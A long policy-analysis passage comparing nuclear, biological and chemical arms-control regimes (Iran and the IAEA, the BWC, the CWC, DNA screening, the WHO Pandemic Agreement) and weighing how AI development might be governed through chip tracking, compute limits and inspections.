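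The IAEA estimates that before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, and enriching it to weapons grade would be a short step. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants. The strikes also ended the inspections the IAEA had used to track the uranium. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kg, which would be nearly five significant quantities, remains at one site, but it has not been able to check.

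Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that Iran declared a new enrichment facility at Isfahan on 12 June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the bombing started. Inspectors have never seen the facility, and the IAEA still doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains any nuclear material. Libnanews notes that failing to verify that material is still in peaceful use is not evidence that anyone has diverted it.

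Iran's parliament responded to the strikes by passing a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA. Of the 223 members present, 221 voted for it, according to Mehr News Agency's *الانسحاب من معاهدة حظر الانتشار النووي*. One condition for resuming cooperation is security for Iran's nuclear sites and scientists. That became harder to meet when a second war began on 28 February 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that nuclear facilities were hit in that war too.

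In September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Russia and China voted against the referral, and both can veto sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, called the move "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

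Diplomats had already tried once to get around the veto, in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The deal let any party that complained of a serious breach trigger the return of earlier UN sanctions, and no permanent member could block this. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in September 2025, but Russia and China refused to recognise the result, which shows that removing a veto does not ensure that great powers will enforce the rules.

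Going into December 2026, Iran was still a member of the NPT, but at least ten bills to leave are before its parliament. In late November Ebrahim Azizi, chair of the parliament's national security commission, said parliament would pass one quickly once the leadership decided to withdraw, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The foreign ministry's spokesman said there had been no such decision, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Иран готов выйти из ДНЯО, заявили в парламенте*.

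Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026, but they have not returned to the bombed sites since June 2025. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a board meeting on 19 November. Four days earlier, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, had ruled out access until the war was over for good and Iran's conditions were met. He also suggested that inspections were probably meant to show how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

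His suspicion is self-serving, but it isn't absurd. *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*, from Al-Ahed News, an outlet sympathetic to Tehran, reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, has likewise asked whether information from inspections could help someone plan the next strike. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in Iraq. A government hiding a stock of uranium would make the same argument, so outsiders can't infer much from the refusal. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025. This is mildly reassuring about those plants, but it doesn't show whether there is a hidden one.

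The strikes may also affect how much other governments value membership. A nuclear-weapon state and a nuclear-armed country outside the treaty attacked a member's inspected facilities, while nobody has attacked North Korea since it left and tested a bomb. Some Iranian politicians conclude that Iran should leave and build a bomb too. Tabnak's *نباید در دام ساخت بمب اتمی بیفتیم* summarises an article by Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, who argues that Iran should stay because leaving to build a weapon could expose it to more attacks before the weapon was ready. His argument is strong for a country whose enemies are already watching it closely, but it would be weaker for one that nobody suspects.

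### Disarmament and the danger that remains

The nuclear-weapon states have kept much less of their side of the bargain. The world had roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s and has far fewer now, but the big cuts came from the end of the Cold War and separate agreements between Washington and Moscow. SIPRI (2026) gives these estimates for January 2026.

| Country | Position under the NPT | Usable warheads | All warheads, including retired ones |
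|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Nuclear-weapon state | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | Nuclear-weapon state | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | Nuclear-weapon state | 620 | 620 |
| France | Nuclear-weapon state | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | Nuclear-weapon state | 225 | 225 |
| India | Never joined | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | Never joined | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | Never joined | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | Announced withdrawal in 2003 | 60 | 60 |
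| Total | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The total number of warheads fell by 54 in a year, but only because the United States and Russia were still dismantling old ones. The number of usable warheads rose by about 130. This was the ninth annual increase in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). SIPRI expects the total to start rising too, because dismantling is slowing down and deployment is speeding up.

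No treaty has limited the two largest nuclear arsenals since New START expired in February 2026. The United States and Russia signed it in 2010. It capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and let each inspect the other's bases, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023. SIPRI warns that both countries will probably deploy more warheads in the coming years, which they could do fairly quickly by loading more onto their existing missiles.

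The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty. Their conference in May 2026 was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that a major obstacle was a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the sentence, while Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States had blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

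The conference's president, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", which may be too strong. A failed conference doesn't change any member's legal obligations, and members didn't rush to leave after earlier failures in 1980, 1990 and 2005. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks the meetings should stop focusing on regional disputes. The failures are more worrying as a sign that members no longer agree on what they owe each other, especially on disarmament.

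Changes in America's alliances could do more damage. If allied countries have stayed non-nuclear largely because the United States protects them, doubts about that protection should make them reconsider. There are some early signs of this. SIPRI reports that several European countries, including Germany, want new nuclear arrangements with France and Britain to supplement the American ones, and that President Emmanuel Macron has ordered an increase in France's arsenal. This suggests that these countries' restraint depends on an ally's nuclear weapons as well as on their own treaty commitments. None of this is proliferation under the treaty, as long as France and Britain keep control of their weapons.

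Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons reduces the risk of nuclear war, because fewer countries can start one. Nine nuclear powers make 36 pairs that could fight each other, while 25 would make 300. Most of those pairs have no quarrel, so the risk of war would not rise as fast as the number of pairs. But each new arsenal brings another chance of an accident or a false alarm.

The NPT does very little to reduce the risk of nuclear war among the existing nuclear powers. The five nuclear-weapon states have about 96 percent of the world's warheads, and the treaty lets them keep those weapons while they negotiate disarmament. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them American or Russian, are on ballistic missiles kept on high alert. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Both governments took steps to avoid escalation, but the NPT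 did not require either of them to do so.

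## What do the biological weapons rules show?

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) is stricter than the NPT because it bans biological weapons for every member, with no exception like the one for the five nuclear-weapon states. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited the use of these weapons in war but let states make and store them. The BWC has 189 members but no independent body to inspect whether they comply (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

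### A ban on purposes

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. The BWC doesn't list forbidden organisms, because almost any organism may have a lawful use in medicine or in defence against disease. The wording has lasted well because it covers even pathogens that people can engineer in 2026 but could not have made in 1972.

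An inspector can see a fermentation tank but not what its owner intends to do with it. Vaccine makers grow dangerous microbes, and many public laboratories store them. The IAEA's method of accounting for plutonium wouldn't help much either, because microbes, unlike plutonium, multiply. A government could destroy a large stock and keep enough to replace it.

Suppose inspectors visit 10,000 laboratories and factories, five of which secretly make weapons. If they identify 90 percent of the weapons sites but wrongly accuse 5 percent of the innocent ones, they would find four or five weapons sites and accuse about 500 innocent ones. Fewer than one accusation in a hundred would be right.

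Even full knowledge of what a country did may not reveal its purpose. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, without a live agent, to learn how to defend against it. American officials considered this lawful, but some arms control experts thought it broke the ban on delivery devices. If Russia had done the same, the United States would probably have suspected it of developing a weapon.

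### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped draft the BWC and then expanded its own weapons programme in secret. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that hid military work. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible, and a visiting research team found that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

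Western governments learned how large the programme was only in 1989, when a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. That was 17 years after the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention. With the original payoffs in the repeated game, a country would need a d of at least 0.96 to resist the temptation to cheat if its cheating would go unnoticed for that long.

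Distrust also seems to have played a part. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. President Richard Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, but Soviet officials thought this was a trick. Alibek changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. This is one defector's account, but it suggests that inspections could have reassured honest officials as well as catching cheats.

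Exposure had few consequences. Russia, the United States and Britain agreed in 1992 to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, and Russia never opened its main military laboratories. BWC members can complain to the UN Security Council, but Russia has a veto there. Russia was the first country to use this procedure, when it complained in 2022 about American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Only Russia and China voted for its proposal to investigate.

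### Why there are no inspectors

In 1995 the members began negotiating a protocol that would have added inspections. The draft would have required states to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept visits to them and admit investigators when another member suspected a violation. The talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American biodefence work and commercial secrets.

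The American objection had some force, since a careful government was unlikely to put its weapons work in a building it had declared. Coe and Vaynman describe the same problem, in which an inspection exposes too much about the inspected country without detecting enough cheating. But the protocol's supporters hoped to make cheating riskier and more expensive, which inspections could do without being certain to catch it. Iraq offers some support for their view. In 1995 UN inspectors showed that Iraq had imported far more nutrient medium for growing microbes than its hospitals could use, and it soon admitted to having made biological weapons. However, those inspectors had powers that Iraq accepted only after losing a war.

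The remaining measures are mostly voluntary in practice. Members are supposed to send annual reports on their laboratories and outbreaks, but in a typical year only about half do. The Geneva unit that supports them started in 2006 with three employees and now has four, one in a post that expires in 2027. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) would increase the number to seven. Toby Ord has pointed out that the BWC had a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant.

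### What inspection did for chemical weapons

Members might instead have built an inspection system like the one under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). CWC inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has 193 member states, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague*.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
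|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 1975 | 1997 |
| What members report | Laboratories and outbreaks, though many send nothing | Weapons, weapons plants and many civilian chemical factories |
| Routine inspections | None | Of weapons sites and a selection of factories |
| When a member suspects cheating | Consultation, or a complaint to the Security Council | A "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice |
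| Permanent staff | 4 | About 500 |

The CWC also bans weapons by purpose, so that can't be the whole reason the BWC has no inspectors. Unlike the BWC, the CWC also lists chemicals that members must declare. This works because an army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, which it has to make and store somewhere. OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline.

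The rules for challenge inspections reverse the usual veto. Once a member requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's 41-member council vote to stop it. No member has ever requested one, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing and the accused could respond with an accusation of its own.

Syria shows that a determined government can keep and use chemical weapons despite all this. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Under the threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the CWC within weeks and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW later found that Syrian government forces had dropped chlorine on several towns and used sarin again in April 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigation. OPCW members gave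 the organisation's staff the power to name culprits, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was very mild outcasting for a government fighting for survival. After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors in, and the OPCW said there might be more than 100 sites to examine, many more than Assad had declared.

Inspection still achieved a lot in Syria. The chemicals removed from the country in 2014 could not be used in later attacks, and the investigators' findings made the government's denials hard to believe. The failure came mostly afterwards, when other states had the evidence but could not agree on a response.

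### Is an unverified ban worth having?

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it was a member of the BWC, so critics have reason to regard an unverified ban as nearly worthless. Such a ban could even be harmful if honest states disarm while dishonest ones gain a lead. The United States still accuses Russia and North Korea of having offensive programmes. Both deny it, and no international body has the power to find out who is right.

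Richard Guthrie, who has reported on BWC meetings for two decades, is more positive about the treaty in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). He notes that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and gives the BWC a major part of the credit. This claim has the same weakness as similar ones about the NPT, because most governments may never have wanted the weapons. Germs act slowly, are hard to aim and may infect the attacker's own people. Nixon gave up biological weapons before the BWC existed, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons.

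The behaviour of violators is better evidence for the power of shame. No government today admits to having biological weapons or claims a right to them, whereas nuclear powers parade their missiles. The Soviet Union went to great expense to disguise its programme and lied about Sverdlovsk for 13 years. Secrecy also makes a weapon less useful, because a hidden weapon can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, an army can't openly train with it, and any scientist who defects can expose it. A ban that forces violators to hide their weapons therefore has some effect even without inspectors.

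This effect is probably strongest on governments that have little use for the weapons anyway. Syria denied its chemical attacks and still gained ground with them, so shame did not remove the incentive to use them. Shame also does not restrain a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons in the early 1990s before it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. To deal with such groups, the BWC requires members to outlaw the weapons at home.

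An unverified ban on biological weapons seems worth having, but its record comes from a time when most armies found these weapons unattractive. We can't assume it would hold if biotechnology made them easier to control.

### Another attempt at verification

In 2022 the BWC's members created a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification back on the agenda for the first time in 21 years. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that by August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the five-day final session for 7–11 December 2026. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

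The 93.5 percent figure is less encouraging than it looks because the group works by consensus. Any member can block the report, and if the whole report fails, states can withdraw their consent to every paragraph. Most delegations broadly support the draft, but Iran and Russia have objected, and in August the United States questioned whether verification measures should be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another old dispute, in which some countries want easier access to biological materials and technology, while others insist on their right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon.

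Even if members adopted the October 2025 draft, it would not bring inspectors soon. The draft would create another working group, on compliance and verification. The group would report to the review conference due in 2032, 31 years after the protocol collapsed, unless members called a special conference earlier.

In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the BWC with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, urges members to use the political opening and worry less about the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) notes that Trump spent less than two minutes on the subject, after more than two decades of American opposition to verification, and the Council on Foreign Relations says he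 gave no details. AI could plausibly search trade records, scientific papers and satellite images for signs of a hidden programme. But it would still have to infer the purpose of equipment that has innocent uses, and Russia or China would be unlikely to accept the findings of an American system they could not examine.

The UN secretary-general can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack with chemical or biological weapons. Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked in October 2026 for a review of this mechanism, whose rules date from 1989, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). Rules that old may well need updating, but a review would give governments that dislike independent investigations a chance to restrict them.

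### Laboratories and DNA companies

In bioengineering, most of the people who could cause harm work for universities and companies. Many of them order custom-made DNA from a firm, which then has a chance to stop a dangerous order. The firm's software compares the requested sequence with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. A specialist reviews any match, because harmless organisms share a lot of DNA with harmful ones. The firm also checks who the customer is and whether they have a good reason to want the DNA. It can then fill the order, refuse it or alert the authorities.

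The main industry association, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, says its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity and screen all their orders. In most countries, other firms have no legal duty to screen. Screening costs money and loses customers, so firms that screen are at a disadvantage. Some laboratories have machines that make DNA on site, so they don't need an outside supplier. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a report in Science listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise".

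Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software often missed them. They warned the software's developers before publishing, and the updated versions caught most of the redesigned sequences. Turning DNA into a weapon still takes laboratory skill. Homeland Security Newswire lists an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of a 2025 trial in which novices tried laboratory work with AI help. The AI's advice was often wrong. That is mildly reassuring about mid-2025 models, but newer ones are considerably more capable.

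### Scientists who stop themselves

The usual example of scientists restraining themselves is the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where about 140 participants agreed to match precautions to the danger of each experiment. Riskier work would need sealed laboratories and weakened microbes that could not survive outside the lab. The US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and could withhold grants from those who ignored them. It relaxed the guidelines as experience showed that most of the work was safe.

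Asilomar had unusually good conditions. Few laboratories could do the experiments, public money paid for most of them, and researchers had reason to fear infecting themselves. In human gene editing, one researcher broke with the consensus. An international summit declared in 2015 that it would be irresponsible, for the time being, to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. Professional disapproval had not stopped him, so national law was needed. Harari had worried that a country might seek an advantage from engineered babies, but in this case China punished the researcher.

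The most recent example is *mirror life*. Proteins and DNA could in principle exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium and that the predators of ordinary bacteria might be unable to eat it, so it could spread through people, animals and plants with little resistance. They recommended that nobody build one unless new evidence showed it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her project. A UNESCO bioethics committee has since recommended a worldwide moratorium.

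So far the restraint appears to be holding, but it has required little sacrifice. The scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, and no company or army depends on having one. It is harder to decide where research should stop along the way. Mirror-image molecules might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists object to limits on that research. A ban on only the finished bacterium might come too late, but an earlier limit would block useful work.

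### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. It is meant to help countries prevent and respond to pandemics, whatever their origin, and is not an arms control treaty. It fits Harari's formula almost exactly, because it explicitly gives WHO no power to change national laws or order lockdowns. But countries can't sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens (Africa Global Village, *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, 2026).

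The annex would be a bargain between countries that find new pathogens and countries that make vaccines. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed* (2026), whose headline is premature, reports that richer countries want new genetic data to be available quickly and easily. In January 2020 Chinese scientists put the genome of the Covid-19 virus in a public database, which helped researchers develop vaccines fast. Poorer countries had to wait for those vaccines, so they want a guaranteed share of future ones in return for their data. Some would give database access only to users who sign a contract with WHO.

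Countries with virus samples have some leverage, as Indonesia showed in 2007 when it stopped sharing samples of bird flu because it expected that it could not afford the resulting vaccines. That dispute led to a WHO agreement on influenza in which companies that use the samples promise vaccines or other benefits. Reciprocity works better here than in the BWC because each group of countries can withhold something the other wants.

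Progress has nevertheless been slow. In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). After another two weeks of talks in November, they reported significant progress and scheduled three more rounds for early 2027 (Boursorama, *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies*, 2026). They now aim to finish in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Sixty countries would then have to ratify the agreement before it took effect. The United States, which has a very large pharmaceutical industry, left WHO in January 2026 and is unlikely to ratify it.

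## Could AI be governed on the nuclear model?

A country can hide a biological weapons programme in an ordinary laboratory, which is largely why the BWC has no inspectors. The most capable AI models are trained in data centres full of specialised chips, which cost billions of dollars and use as much electricity as a city. These are harder to hide, so in that respect AI looks more like uranium enrichment than microbiology, and most proposals for an AI treaty borrow from the nuclear rules.

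Developers *train* a model by having chips adjust billions of numbers, called its *weights*, until it performs well. Running the finished model is called *inference*. *Training compute* is the number of calculations used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Models with more training compute have generally been more capable, so training compute gives a rough measure of a model's danger before the model exists.

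### The analogy, piece by piece

| Nuclear system | AI counterpart | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Advanced AI chips | They are expensive and few companies can make them | Ordinary businesses use them for harmless work |
| Enrichment | Large training runs | They need big, visible plants | Anyone with access can copy the product, and the work gets easier every year |
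| Nuclear suppliers | Makers of chips and chip-making machines | A few firms could cut off a buyer | China is building its own supply chain |
| The IAEA | An AI inspectorate | Registers, cameras and visits | It would have to inspect the great powers |

The nuclear analogy is strongest for the chip supply. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, TSMC of Taiwan makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by comparison, has to keep 48 governments to its rules. A hidden stock of AI chips also loses much of its value within a few years as the chips go out of date, whereas plutonium lasts for millennia.

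AI chips are used mainly for civilian purposes, and the same chip can serve a hospital or help train a dangerous model. Nuclear inspectors can learn a lot from the material itself, because reactor fuel is too weakly enriched to make a bomb. Inspectors of AI chips would have to know what each cluster of chips was doing.

Training an AI model resembles enriching uranium in that it is the expensive step. Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, note that a model that costs millions of dollars to train may cost a few cents each time someone uses it. The resemblance ends once training is over. A theft of 8 kg of plutonium shows up as a shortfall in the plant's accounts, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. Some developers also publish their weights, and no treaty can recall those.

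The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips and chip-making machines to China. Emery‑Xu and colleagues explain that it could do this largely alone because chip companies everywhere depended on American design software, but they doubt that the advantage will last. A treaty would also need Taiwan, which China claims and most governments don't recognise as a state. Including Taiwan would have a precedent, since it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear plants under a three-way arrangement with the United States.

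The nuclear analogy is weakest on inspections. The IAEA mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, but an AI inspectorate would have to start with the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. Emery‑Xu and colleagues reviewed arms treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case of major powers limiting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Major powers gave up biological weapons when they had nuclear ones. The United States accepted limits on missile defences in 1972, then left the treaty once such defences began to look workable. The INF Treaty perhaps comes closest to being a counterexample, but both sides could still hit the same targets with other missiles.

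Private companies lead AI development, which may help governance because national law can bind them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as governments notice how far behind they are and build their own systems.

The last difference is that nobody in 1968 doubted what a nuclear weapon does to a city, whereas AI researchers disagree about how dangerous AI is. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task, while most put the chance lower. This matters because in the stag hunt between countries A and B, a disagreement between 1 percent and 3 percent was enough to start a race.

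### An "IAEA for AI"

The mildest proposal is for an inspectorate. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that existing AI summits and national AI safety institutes could lead to an International AI Agency, which would set safeguard standards, share the benefits of AI and eventually inspect data centres. Inspections would begin with trials at only the largest clusters. They would have to protect trade secrets, because fear of losing such secrets led American drug companies to lobby against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention.

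An agency like this could come before any treaty that limits AI, as the IAEA did when it opened 13 years before the NPT took effect. But it couldn't accuse anyone of breaking a limit until states had agreed on one. Much of the literature is pessimistic about states agreeing on a single system. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this work, says AI governance may instead become a patchwork of overlapping bodies. Because software is hard to verify, proposals for military AI often cover only a few well-defined capabilities and leave the rest to norms and information sharing.

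### A club of AI powers

Emery‑Xu and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, which they call NPT+. A few great powers would keep advanced AI, stop it from spreading, and agree among themselves on norms for its use. Excluded countries would get compensation and could use the finished models over the internet, without holding the weights.

The great powers might accept this because they would give up little. Their laboratories would stay closed to inspectors, and it is easier to track chips crossing a border than to watch what a rival does with them at home. They would also have less to fear from cheating, since the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

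Clubs tend to weaken because members want to sell to outsiders or do favours for allies, and their commitment fades when the danger seems to recede. In the 1990s, a looser arrangement replaced the Western countries' strict Cold War controls on exports to the Communist bloc.

The bigger problem is that the club's members may keep racing one another. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after any attack, an extra warhead added little, and they could agree to stop adding them. Emery‑Xu and colleagues say nobody knows whether the benefits of improving AI will level off in the same way. If each improvement remains worth a serious risk, the race will continue. So although NPT+ is the easiest of these systems to create, it does the least about the race that worries Harari.

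### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that expects superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Their paper includes a full draft treaty of fifteen articles, which often uses the NPT and the CWC as models.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
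|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | US and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing first |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

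The ban would not affect the use of existing models, but it would stop developers from making better ones by adding compute. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which could admit others later. Within 120 days, every country would have to register its large clusters and move them into declared facilities. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A country that refused to join could not buy AI chips, and one that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large clusters.

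If sanctions and diplomacy failed, any member could take "Protective Actions" against a country trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review each attack afterwards.

Two of these provisions look like serious weaknesses. One requires a consensus of the Council for challenge inspections, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own sites. No single country can do that under the CWC. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the data and letting each gather its own intelligence, so a refusal would at least put the other on guard.

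The other weakness is the use of force. Scher and colleagues cite the strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent, but those strikes ended the inspections that had kept track of Iran's uranium. Iran also has no nuclear weapons. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States, which do have them, would risk the kind of war that the rules in this field exist to prevent, so the threat would be credible mainly against weaker countries.

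The draft also tests Harari's distinction between rules and government. Every member would formally remain sovereign, but a country could not escape the ban by refusing to sign or by leaving, and two governments would control the inspectorate and its rules. For this one technology, that arrangement is much closer to world government than anything in the NPT.

### How would anyone check?

Checking compliance with a limit on AI training starts where the chips are made. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that key parts of the chip industry register their production sites with a central verifier. Inspectors could then track each new chip from those sites to a declared data centre.

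Chips already in use are harder to trace. Scher and colleagues think governments could easily find a site with 100,000 H100s and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and think fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find. Larger sites are easier to find partly because they use more electricity. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, 100,000 chips use 140 megawatts, which no grid operator could overlook. Sixteen chips use about 22 kilowatts, roughly as much as one public car charger.

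At declared sites, inspectors would have to tell banned training from permitted inference. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could limit a cluster to running existing models. Cameras would show whether anyone had replaced the cables or added chips. Operators would also declare what they had run, and inspectors would repeat some of the jobs to check the results. A small sample could be enough. If a cheat split an illegal run into 300 falsely declared jobs and inspectors repeated 1 percent of all jobs at random, they would have about a 5 percent chance of missing every false one.

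Much of this equipment already exists. Data centres routinely have cameras, though inspectors would probably want to install their own. The IAEA uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear plants. The technology for chips that could report or restrict their own use is much less developed. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that could withstand a capable government, and in late 2025 they knew of no significant progress since. Cruder versions might take only months. Until something better is available, Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site or the chips switched off.

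Rivals would also have to trust the device. Emery‑Xu and colleagues point out that each country would want to see exactly how it works, but that this knowledge would help someone tamper with it.

Inspectors can confirm that nobody is training a large new model, but they have much more trouble telling whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as research on better AI. The draft mostly does not restrict inference, the running of existing models, because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance that research much. This assumption is now weaker, since the models of late 2026 are considerably better at such research.

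A secret data centre would leave little time to react. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume for an H100, a hidden cluster of 1,000 could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the proposed limit, in about four months, and a cluster of 10,000 could do it in 12 days. Intelligence agencies would therefore have to find the larger cluster during construction or hear about it from someone who worked there, which is why the draft offers whistleblowers asylum.

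### A limit that wears away

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays the same from year to year, but better algorithms and data keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of AI ability. Scher and colleagues use a threefold reduction each year. If the uranium requirement fell at that rate, the IAEA's significant quantity would drop from 25 kg to less than 1 kg in three years.

Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will have fallen by a factor of F after

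ln F / ln r years.

If the compute needed to train the dangerous model fell tenfold, the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would no longer cover it. After a thousandfold fall, developers could train the model without telling anyone.

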